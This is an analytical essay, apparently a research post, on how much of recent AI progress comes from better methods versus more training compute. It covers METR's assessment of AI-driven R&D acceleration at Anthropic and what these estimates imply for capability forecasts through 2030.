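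The combined gains are 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year. At sixfold a year, they would have been about 47,000-fold. Much of the gap must come from what the experiment leaves out, such as reinforcement learning, long reasoning and methods that companies keep secret. The small size of the runs also matters, but it could bias the result in either direction.

Careful selection of text may help large models less than small ones, and Patel and Han add that strict selection can even do harm, because it leaves so little text that the developer must repeat it dozens of times. This problem is worse than it would be under the best split of compute between model size and training text, because leading models train on up to 100 times as much text as that split requires.

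The amount of text, on the other hand, matters far more in large runs. At 10¹⁹ operations, the best split between model size and data uses about 6 billion tokens, and OpenWebText has enough. At 10²³, it uses about 580 billion, which would take 64 passes through OpenWebText, and repetition works well only up to about four. The experiment therefore misses most of the benefit of a larger dataset.

An effective-compute calculation also undervalues research on models. As Patel and Han point out, much of that research went into making large runs possible. As networks and clusters grow, training becomes unstable, runs out of memory and slows down. A method that prevents these problems may save no compute in a small run that would have worked anyway, even if a large run would be impossible without it. The calculation would count the resulting gain as a gain from scale.

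### Improvements that pay only in large runs

Some methods also save a larger share of the compute as runs get bigger. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) examined an earlier estimate that methods became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They tested the best-known innovations of that period in small models and found a combined gain of less than tenfold. Other innovations they surveyed added less than another tenfold, so the total was under 100-fold, or less than 1% of the estimated gain.

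"On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI" compared two network designs at different scales: the LSTM, the standard for text until about 2017, and the transformer, which today's language models use. The transformer's loss fell faster with compute than the LSTM's, so its advantage grew with scale. Extrapolating this to the largest models and adding smaller innovations, the paper accounts for a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023, most of it from the switch to the transformer.

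As a hypothetical example, suppose that an old and a new method reach the same loss at 10¹⁵ operations, and that beyond this point the reducible loss falls with compute C as C^−0.12 for the old method and C^−0.15 for the new one. To match the new method at C operations, the old method needs (C/10¹⁵)^0.25 times as much compute. That is 10 times as much when the new method uses 10¹⁹ operations and 100 times as much when it uses 10²³.

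Suppose a developer moves from the old method at 10¹⁹ operations to the new one at 10²³. Measured in old-method operations, effective compute rises from 10¹⁹ to 10²⁵, a factor of a million. If the developer changes the method first, the method accounts for a factor of 10 and the added compute for 100,000. If the developer adds the compute first, the compute accounts for 10,000 and the method for 100. Whichever change comes second is credited with an extra factor of 10, and no measurement can assign that factor to the method or the compute alone.

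The transformer can't explain why progress since 2019 looks so much faster at the frontier than in Patel and Han's experiment, because all their recipes already used it. Gundlach's team also found that many of the other innovations depended little on scale. But one later improvement, dividing compute properly between model size and training data, did depend on scale. Around 2020 and 2021, developers trained models of very different sizes on roughly 300 billion tokens. By the refitted Chinchilla formula, that amount is ideal for a model with about 15 billion parameters, so a developer at that scale had nothing to gain from a better division. Training Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters, wasted more than half the compute, so dividing it properly was worth a factor of about 2.3 at that scale.

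Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a compute saving is as large at 10²⁵ operations as at 10²¹, because they had too little data to check. If savings do grow with scale, developers needed larger training runs to obtain part of the 54% that Ho and colleagues attribute to efficiency.

### Small models that overtake large ones

Sara Hooker, who used to lead the research lab of the AI company Cohere, draws nearly the opposite lesson in *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025). She argues that the relation between training compute and performance is uncertain and changing quickly, and that small models now regularly beat much larger ones. Meta's Llama 3 8B (2024) outperforms Falcon 180B, which came out a year earlier with 22 times as many parameters. One of Cohere's Aya models, with 8 billion parameters, outperforms BLOOM, which has 176 billion. If the relation is this loose,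 spending ever more on compute looks like a worse bet than searching for better methods.

These examples exaggerate the difference in scale because they compare parameters rather than training compute, the measure that matters for scaling laws. Llama 3 8B trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon on 3.5 trillion, so by the formula C ≈ 6ND, Llama used about a fifth as much compute as Falcon, a much smaller gap than their parameter counts suggest. BLOOM trained on only 366 billion tokens, so Llama 3 8B used nearly twice as much compute as BLOOM.

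The comparisons are also between models from different years. They are good evidence that methods and data improved, but testing the effect of scale requires comparing a large and a small model of the same generation. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 scored 82% on the exam-style benchmark MMLU, while the 8-billion version scored 68%. Hooker's argument works much better as a warning against judging a model's ability by its size or training compute without considering when it was made.

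Another reply is that small models often learn from large ones. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two ways of teaching mathematics to the same model of 32 billion parameters. The model solved 47% of the problems in a competition when trained directly with reinforcement learning, and 72.6% when trained on answers from R1, a model about 20 times its size. The small model was cheap to train only because the large one already existed. Even Llama 3 benefited from bigger models, since Meta used Llama 2 to help build the filters that selected its training text.

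This only partly restores the case for scale, because a large model is trained once and any number of small models can then learn from it. But a small model's own training compute understates the compute needed to make it. Developers may also have achieved some of the 13-fold yearly fall in the price of a given score by having large models teach small ones, so part of that fall may depend on scale too.

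### METR's study of Anthropic

All these estimates come from public data or small experiments. METR, by contrast, examined Anthropic's internal records for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at the company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work.

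Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information before publication and used it freely, so METR could state its main conclusions but not most of the evidence it found most informative. Xataka's *Anthropic pidió frenar el desarrollo de la IA*, a Spanish news report, lists among the removals the division of progress among compute, data and algorithms, which is the figure this section needs. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defends the removals, saying the details are commercially sensitive and would show others how to go faster. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgement more than METR would like.

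METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times as fast. The published evidence is Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, which rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and by 29 points a year afterwards. The later rate is 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% range from 1.5 to 2.8.

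Anthropic's earlier published estimate was about 1.7, according to thezvi, and adding newer unreleased models raised it to 1.9. The choice of analysis affects the estimate more. Bot Mutiny reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under alternative choices, and that it is 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR gives two possible explanations for this lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

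METR was also confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. We can infer little from this about how much compute contributes in total. Suppose that 54% of Anthropic's progress before the acceleration came from efficiency and 46% from compute, as in Ho and colleagues' central estimate for the field. If the rate of progress doubles while compute grows at its old pace, compute's share falls to 23%, but it still contributes the same number of points per year.

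Efficiency would have to improve 2.9 times as fast to make up the difference. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reaches a similar figure of 2.5 to 3. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study and did not see the unpublished version. On these numbers, the efficiency gain would rise from sixfold a year to about 160-fold, which is hard to believe for savings in training compute alone. Better reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, which the method also counts as savings, probably account for much of the gain.

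### Other explanations of the speed-up

Anthropic's progress may have sped up for a more familiar reason than AI assistance. nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024) that the field's acceleration in 2024 happened at OpenAI, and that Anthropic's public models show no such break until late 2025. Each company sped up once, by a factor of about two. OpenAI's acceleration came with reasoning models and large-scale RL, and nobody credited it to AI assistance, so Anthropic's could be the same change a year later.

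METR's finding on compute doesn't rule this out. Anthropic could have moved compute from pretraining to RL while the total grew at its usual pace, or it could have become better at RL. If so, the doubling would be partly a gain from scaling RL that OpenAI had already made. METR saw figures for compute in each kind of training, so it could have spotted such a shift, but readers of the public version can't tell what it saw.

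dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replots the published scores and finds that a one-off jump with the Mythos models fits them well if the slope also rises to 1.63 times its earlier value. Mythos models are larger than Anthropic's previous ones, so part of the jump would be a gain from scale. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview, quotes a statement that its advances came without significant help from AI, and suggests more training compute as another factor.

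It is also fairly easy to find a break in a capability index by chance. When Ho and colleagues ran their test for accelerations on artificial data that contained none, it raised a false alarm 38% of the time. METR had a full year of data and many other records, so its conclusion is better supported than one based only on a break in an index. But the evidence that outsiders can check supports "somewhat faster" much better than "twice as fast".

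### How much of it is AI assistance

METR guesses that AI causes most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but is substantially uncertain about this. It thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025. AI speeds up Anthropic's researchers mostly by assisting them and, in METR's understanding, can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training.

Cotra estimates that doubling the pace of progress today would take enough assistance to multiply researchers' labour by about ten. She assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter equally in the search for better methods, so the speed of the search is proportional to the square root of each. Without more computing power for experiments, making methods improve two to three times as fast would take four to nine times the labour. Her estimate is higher because good ideas get harder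 to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

Anthropic's employees give a similar number. In informal polls, those who used its most capable internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. A few months earlier, with Claude Mythos 5, they had reported half that. The agreement is limited evidence, because Cotra's calculation starts from METR's doubling and self-reports are unreliable. A survey by METR (2026) found that participants believed AI had made them three times as fast but had multiplied the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2. METR's staff gave the lowest answers of any group, perhaps because they knew of earlier research in which people overestimated how much AI sped them up. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers produced eight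 times as many lines of code a day as before, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity.

Large speedups for individual engineers can also lead to much smaller speedups in overall AI progress. *My picture of the present in AI*, which predates METR's study, estimated that AI made engineering 1.6 times as fast but overall progress only 1.15 or 1.2 times as fast. The overall effect is smaller because engineering is only part of research labour, labour is only one input to better methods, and better methods supply perhaps 60 to 80% of progress.

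The computing power used for experiments makes it harder still to divide the credit for progress. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45. When AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, so a company has a strong incentive to buy more computing power for experiments. If it raises both inputs by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the combined effect. Taking 55% of METR's 80% leaves about 44% for AI assistance, in line with Tadepalli's conclusion that the share drops below half.

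Tadepalli argues that Anthropic had reason to do this but doesn't show that it did. However, Anthropic's total spending on compute has been growing about fourfold a year, and most of it goes to research. METR's finding concerned training compute, so it is compatible with faster growth in compute for experiments. If that growth occurred, some of what looks like research progress would come from scale, in the laboratory's experiments instead of its final training runs.

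The type of research also matters. Patel and Han cite Ryan Greenblatt's observation that many past improvements in datasets came from trying a change, training a model and measuring the result. AI systems could do much of that work, given enough chips to train the test models. Ideas as consequential as the transformer are rarer and harder to find by trial and error.

### The part left for scale

Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that better algorithms had driven most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years, but that compute remained "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both statements can be true if a developer uses most of its compute to find better methods. According to IT之家, McCandlish also attributes much of the recent gain to better algorithms, and expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the algorithm research, even if training runs hardly grow.

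Anthropic's runs below 10²⁶ operations support the first statement. Such a run uses less than five times GPT-4's compute, and by Ho and colleagues' slope, that increase adds at most 0.27 units of ability. A model that advanced the frontier in 2026 must have been better than GPT-5, which is 1.05 units above GPT-4. So extra training compute explains at most about a quarter of the improvement in those models, and methods, data, RL and longer reasoning explain the rest.

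A graph of the best models against their training compute therefore overstates the returns to scale. The leading models gained 0.55 units a year while compute grew about 4.5-fold a year, which looks like 0.84 units for each tenfold increase, or 20 points on Epoch AI's index. The Llama families, where the methods stayed the same, suggest 0.39 units, or 9 points. A developer gets the higher gain if its methods keep improving at the usual rate while it scales up, but only the lower gain comes from scale with existing methods.

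The same evidence leaves more room for gains of that narrower kind. If Anthropic reached the frontier with less than 10²⁶ operations, it has yet to use its current methods with the compute that a one-gigawatt site could supply in 90 days, which is 28 times as much. At 9 points per tenfold increase, such a run would add about 13 points, roughly a year of progress at the field's pace before 2026. However, the 9-point figure comes from much weaker models, and a method that works well at 10²⁶ operations may stop working at a larger scale or, like the transformer, may bring larger gains there.

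## What the claim implies for forecasts of the next one to three years

Even if a one-gigawatt training run would add about a year of progress, AI won't necessarily get a year further than forecasters expect, because many forecasts already include gains of this kind. Whether to add more to a forecast depends on how the forecaster made it.

Some forecasters plot a capability measure, such as the ECI or METR's time horizon, against release dates and assume it will keep rising at the same rate. Others estimate how fast compute and efficiency will grow and how much capability each increase will bring.

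### Extending a trend

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months for six years, or grown 3.3-fold a year. For *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR enlarged its set of tasks and re-estimated 14 of its 33 models. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* estimates growth on the revised figures at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. Over three years, 3.3-fold annual growth multiplies the horizon by 35 and tenfold growth multiplies it by 1,000, so the forecast depends heavily on which years the forecaster fits.

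Both rates already include gains that were once unrealised. In those years developers trained larger models, scaled up RL from almost nothing and let models reason for longer. Anyone who extends the trend assumes that developers will find new sources of gains about as fast as they use up the old ones. Evidence that large gains remain unrealised makes that assumption safer, but it doesn't justify forecasting faster progress than the trend.

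Forecasters can easily count a reserve twice, as the one-gigawatt run shows. Its training compute is 28 times that of a run of 10²⁶ operations, an increase that takes 27 months at the recent growth rate of 4.5-fold a year. A developer who reaches one gigawatt in early 2029 is therefore only keeping up with the trend. The run justifies a forecast above the trend only if it comes sooner, or if the developer's models have kept pace in capability while falling behind in compute. Anthropic's models may have done this in 2026.

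Forecasters can also count the gain from RL twice. The field's trend since 2024 already includes OpenAI's gain from RL. If Anthropic's later doubling was the same gain arriving late, as nostalgebraist suspects, then doubling the field's trend because of Anthropic would count that gain again.

A forecaster who knows nothing about the causes of a trend can still guess how long it will last. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* suggests using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it should be expected to continue. In a simple version, a trend that has lasted T years has a T/(T + t) chance of lasting at least another t years. A seven-year trend then has a 12.5% chance of ending within one year, 22% within two (the figure in the essay), and 30% within three.

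The essay questions what the underlying distribution would mean for AI, and the rule treats the trend as uniform, although its slope changed in 2024. The essay's more useful point is that anyone who expects progress to stop sooner should be able to name the input that will run out.

### Modelling the inputs

The simplest input model multiplies growth in training compute by growth in efficiency to get growth in effective compute. If compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency sixfold, effective compute grows 24-fold, or 1.38 orders of magnitude (tenfold increases). A one-off 30-fold reserve is 1.48 orders of magnitude, which equals about 13 months of growth at that rate. If training compute stopped growing, efficiency would still add 0.78 orders of magnitude a year, or 56% of the previous pace.

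The next table tries other estimates, with the 28-fold reserve of the one-gigawatt run.

| Compute growth a year | Efficiency growth a year | Effective compute growth a year | Value of a 28-fold reserve | Pace left if compute stops growing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4.5-fold (recent trend) | 6-fold (Ho and colleagues) | 27-fold | 12 months | 54% |
| 2.5-fold (growth in AI chip sales) | 6-fold | 15-fold | 15 months | 66% |
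| 4.5-fold | 1.9-fold (Patel and Han) | 9-fold | 19 months | 30% |
| 4.5-fold | 160-fold (Anthropic, if its pace has doubled) | 720-fold | 6 months | 77% |

The faster methods improve, the less time a given stock of chips saves. The last column is somewhat optimistic, because researchers need chips to find better methods. If a company's total compute stopped growing, and not just the compute used in its training runs, efficiency would also improve more slowly.

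Input models can also count the same gain twice. The sixfold estimate already treats the benefits of RL and longer reasoning as savings in training compute, so a forecaster who uses it shouldn't add a separate term for either. A critic raised a related objection to the work of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, arguing that recent progress came from methods that started from a very low base and would soon become too expensive to scale. One of the group's modellers replied that the model allowed for this through its uncertainty about the current trend, and that a median doubling time of 5.5 months was already slower than recent time horizons suggested.

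### A jump or a faster pace

A reserve raises capability once, whereas faster research raises it by more every year. The next table compares the two effects in ECI points. It uses a baseline of 15 points a year, close to the field's pace since 2024, and assumes that the time horizon doubles with every 5 points.

| Assumption | Gain after 1 year | Gain after 3 years | Growth in time horizon after 1 year |
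| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Methods improve but training compute doesn't grow | 8 | 24 | 3-fold |
| The trend continues | 15 | 45 | 8-fold |
| The trend continues, with an extra 28-fold jump in compute in the first year | 28 | 58 | 49-fold |
| The pace doubles | 30 | 90 | 64-fold |

Nobody could tell the extra jump from the doubled pace after one year, but after three years they are 32 points apart, which is more than two years of progress at the old rate. The three-year gains don't convert sensibly into time horizons, because a 90-point gain would mean a 260,000-fold increase, and no one has tested the relation between points and time horizons anywhere near that far.

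The dispute over METR's study of Anthropic is largely about which of these happened. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the philosopher Toby Ord objects that the Mythos models came from a much bigger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump. With that jump accounted for, Anthropic's progress is about 1.4 times as fast as before, rather than twice as fast. dprkay gets 1.63 from a similar fit. From a base of 15 points a year, the next two years would bring 60 points if the pace has doubled and 42 if Ord is right.

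Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that the test scores were only the part of METR's evidence that Anthropic let it publish, and never the main part. METR does say that the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. Outsiders can't check that, so a forecast for 2028 should allow for both possibilities.

### Forecasts that have come due

In early 2025, Ege Erdil predicted for Epoch AI that a tenfold increase in training compute would bring a large jump in capability that year. He gave numbers, which makes the forecast unusually easy to score.

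| Prediction for the end of 2025 | Outcome |
| --- | --- |
| 90% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software | About 81% |
| 75% on FrontierMath | About 25% in October and 40% in December |
| Superhuman performance in competitive programming | An OpenAI system beat every human team at the 2025 world finals for university students |
| No AI able to write a compiler for a language as complex as Rust | Correct, though agents wrote one for C, a simpler language, in February 2026 |
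| OpenAI revenue of $12 billion | About $13 billion |
| New models at two to three times the price per token | GPT-5 cost no more than GPT-4o |

Erdil was close on revenue and too optimistic about FrontierMath, for which *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl) gives the October figure. He was too pessimistic about agents, because he thought even two more years of progress probably wouldn't bring meaningful agency and coherence over long tasks within reach. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives time horizons of 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026).

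Erdil's biggest mistake was about the size of the training runs. He expected the new models to take around 3 × 10²⁶ operations each, along with perhaps a hundredfold increase in RL, but GPT-5's training run was smaller than GPT-4.5's. Bengio and colleagues note that the year's gains came largely without larger training runs. Erdil had good reasons to think the chips would be available, but a forecast based on inputs also has to predict how developers will use their chips. He foresaw the growth in RL, but not that OpenAI would favour it over a larger pretraining run.

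The late-2024 predictions of a plateau failed in a different way. The claim that pretraining had stalled held up for about a year, at least at OpenAI, but those who concluded that AI as a whole would stall overlooked how much RL could add, though Erdil did not. In 2025 the best score on Humanity's Last Exam rose from about 5% to 25% by October. Neither side's view of pretraining was much help in predicting that year's progress.

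When more recent forecasts have been wrong, they have mostly underestimated AI progress. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted a 24-hour time horizon by the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. By early March, Cotra considered this much too conservative, because Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours only two and a half months after a model with a five-hour horizon (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). thezvi reports that Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

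The forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?*, a summary of its 2025 study, predicted that AI would help mathematicians turn proof sketches into formal proofs by 2030. By September 2026, OpenAI's models had found and formalised the Navier–Stokes proof.

*AI 2027*, written in 2025, underestimated how soon AI would speed up research and overestimated the length of the tasks it could complete. It placed a doubling of research speed in early 2027, a few months later than METR found it at Anthropic. Its fast scenario had AI completing software tasks by late 2026 that take a person months, but Benjamin Todd estimates from Anthropic's index that the figure is 30 to 40 hours. If both findings are right, AI can greatly speed up research while the tasks it can complete are still far shorter than a research project.

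### Forecasts for 2027 to 2030

If present trends continue, Epoch AI expects training runs of about 10²⁹ operations by 2030, on clusters costing more than $100 billion. It treats continued growth as the default because extrapolation has worked well for a decade and it finds the arguments for a slowdown weak. For example, it doubts that companies will slow training by moving their chips to serving customers. It argues that the two uses receive comparable amounts of compute and should grow together, since better models can do more valuable work.

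Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware, expects pretraining to grow steadily until about 2028 and then more slowly. By then, two-gigawatt systems should allow training runs of about 2 × 10²⁸ operations, around 900 times GPT-4's compute. He thinks another increase of that size would require AI companies to earn around a trillion dollars a year, and that even then chip factories might not be ready until the mid-2030s.

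A fivefold difference in compute amounts to only about six months of progress at 27-fold yearly growth in effective compute, and it falls almost entirely outside the next three years. Whether AI keeps accelerating research matters far more over that period, because a doubled pace would add another three years' worth of ordinary progress.

Jakub Pachocki suggests that AI could bring an avalanche of pretraining advances as soon as 2027, by analogy with the sudden run of results in mathematics. In OpenAI's post, he argues that deep learning could go the same way because its researchers have often missed simple ideas for years. He concedes that deep learning depends more on experiments. This difference is considerable because a computer can check a proof in hours, while an idea for pretraining may need months and a large cluster before anyone knows whether it works at scale.

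OpenAI says it reached its goal of an automated "research intern" in September 2026. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) gives a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher and reports that people still set the research priorities and judge the results. Todd extrapolates from Anthropic's data that Claude will be leading the company's internal research by mid-2027. METR found no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress at Anthropic within 12 months, though its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study.

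Some forecasts based on METR's findings predict very rapid progress. Greenblatt says the study makes superintelligence within one to two years seem much more likely, and Shlegeris puts the chance within one year at about one in three, according to Rodriguez. Anthropic's latest share-offering documents say the company has crossed its own threshold of two years' progress in one, a judgement based partly on what it expects from its next models. These forecasts depend on the acceleration continuing and extending to the parts of research that AI still does badly. Unused compute alone is worth perhaps a year of ordinary progress, which is far too little to support them.

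Governments have mostly preferred scenarios to forecasts. The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* sets out four scenarios, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the British government's science office (GO-Science), describes its scenarios as tools for testing policy, not as predictions.

A complete stall is the hardest of the OECD's four scenarios to reconcile with the evidence for the next three years. Even if training compute stopped growing now, better methods would still sustain about half the recent pace of progress, on the central estimate. A slowdown is much easier to imagine, for instance if RL can no longer be scaled up cheaply and AI helps research less than METR thinks.

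### Measured ability and practical ability

Forecasts of time horizons depend on measurements that have become very noisy. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's test suite had 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time, which left few tasks hard enough to locate its limit. With an interval that wide, a single new result can't distinguish a four-month doubling time from a seven-month one.

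Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that METR's headline figure requires success only half the time and covers only software. Witkin adds in *Against the METR graph* that the human times come from a small and biased sample, and that the tasks are unrealistic in ways METR acknowledges: all can be scored automatically, none involves working with other agents, and few penalise mistakes. If these flaws stay constant, they affect the level of the trend more than its slope. The slope is also wrong if developers are improving their models specifically at the kind of task METR can score.

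*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's updated evaluation, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes some of the results. Capabilities that a program can check kept growing exponentially. But when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Research requires choosing what to test and recognising good arguments, so these failures bear directly on forecasts of automated research.

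In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Ramez Naam challenges the benchmark trends most directly. He finds that on real work inside the companies, models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after raising the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Time horizons inferred from ECI scores are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

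Part of this 33-fold gap was expected, because METR times people who are generally skilled but new to the task, and an expert who knows the code may be up to ten times as fast. That would leave a factor of three or four unexplained. A constant gap would only delay practical ability. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so the delay would be 20 to 35 months at doubling times of four to seven months. Naam makes the stronger claim that the gap is widening, which would put practical ability on a slower trend.

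OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, the company's November update, contains figures that partly support this. Between March and October 2026, its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. An S-shaped curve of the kind METR uses, drawn through the two success rates for each month, gives these task lengths:

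| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |

At 80% success, task length hardly changed, as Naam says. At 50%, it doubled about every five months, much like the benchmark trend. Two points are a weak basis for a curve, and the 80% figures lie well outside the measured range. Still, the pattern is plausible. Agents became much better at long tasks but kept failing on many short ones, perhaps for reasons mostly unrelated to length, such as missing context. Researchers have also given agents more ambitious work as they improve, which would hide some of the progress.

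The relevant row depends on whether someone checks the agent's work. An agent that fails half the time is valuable to an expert who can spot the failures quickly. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of agent time a day in October, at list prices, despite the modest 80% figure. A company that wants to leave an agent unattended needs a success rate far above 80%, and Naam's slower trend is the better guide for that use.

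The Remote Labor Index points to faster practical progress. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) built it from real paid freelance projects. It measures how often people judge an agent's work to be at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. No program scores these projects, so the increase is hard to explain as better performance on automatic tests alone.

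An increase of this size in 13 months is hard to reconcile with the view that benchmark gains barely reach paid work. But freelance projects are tidier than most jobs inside a company, because they come with a written brief and a definite product to deliver, and Fable 5.2 still fell short on nearly six in ten of them. For the next year or two, it seems reasonable to expect rapid gains on self-contained assignments and slower gains where the agent needs context, judgement or very high reliability.

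### Unreleased models and the training delay

Some of the progress the public will see over the next year already exists in unreleased models, so forecasts based only on public models miss it. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express, and its staff used unreleased models for research. As thezvi notes, the public scores alone could reflect a single jump with Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace of progress, but the internal models make that explanation much harder to defend.

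Changes in the delay before release also distort public trends. If the delay grows from two months to six over a year, the public sees only eight months' worth of progress that year. This could easily happen. Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June 2026 and has since delayed the general release of some newer models until its misuse filters improve. If public scores rise more slowly in 2027, or releases come in a burst, that would therefore be weak evidence that the pace of research had changed.

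Anthropic has also delayed the start of pretraining for its next base model from November to January, by at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that no outsider can verify the original date, and that the company had already told investors in October about a delay of more than a month. If pretraining starts in January and takes three or four months, it would finish in April or May, with RL and testing still to come.

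The delay sets that model back by the full six weeks, but the AI Futures Project estimated in December 2026 that it postpones dangerous capabilities across AI as a whole by a median of only two to three days. The overall effect is smaller because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues, its competitors continue their own work, and its chips have other uses.

OpenAI's experience in August 2026 shows how easily chips can be reassigned. After it restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, the compute used for RL on Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week. OpenAI reported that about 85% of the freed compute went to other models. If Anthropic can reassign its chips as easily, a six-week delay would leave unused only about six days' worth of the compute set aside for the run, and the experiments run on the reassigned chips may improve the eventual model.

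Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model in research on more capable ones, and it wants Congress to make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days. A rule for all leading developers would slow the field more than one company's delay, because no competitor could press ahead. It would delay AI's contribution to research, which matters more for forecasts to 2029 than when any one training run starts.
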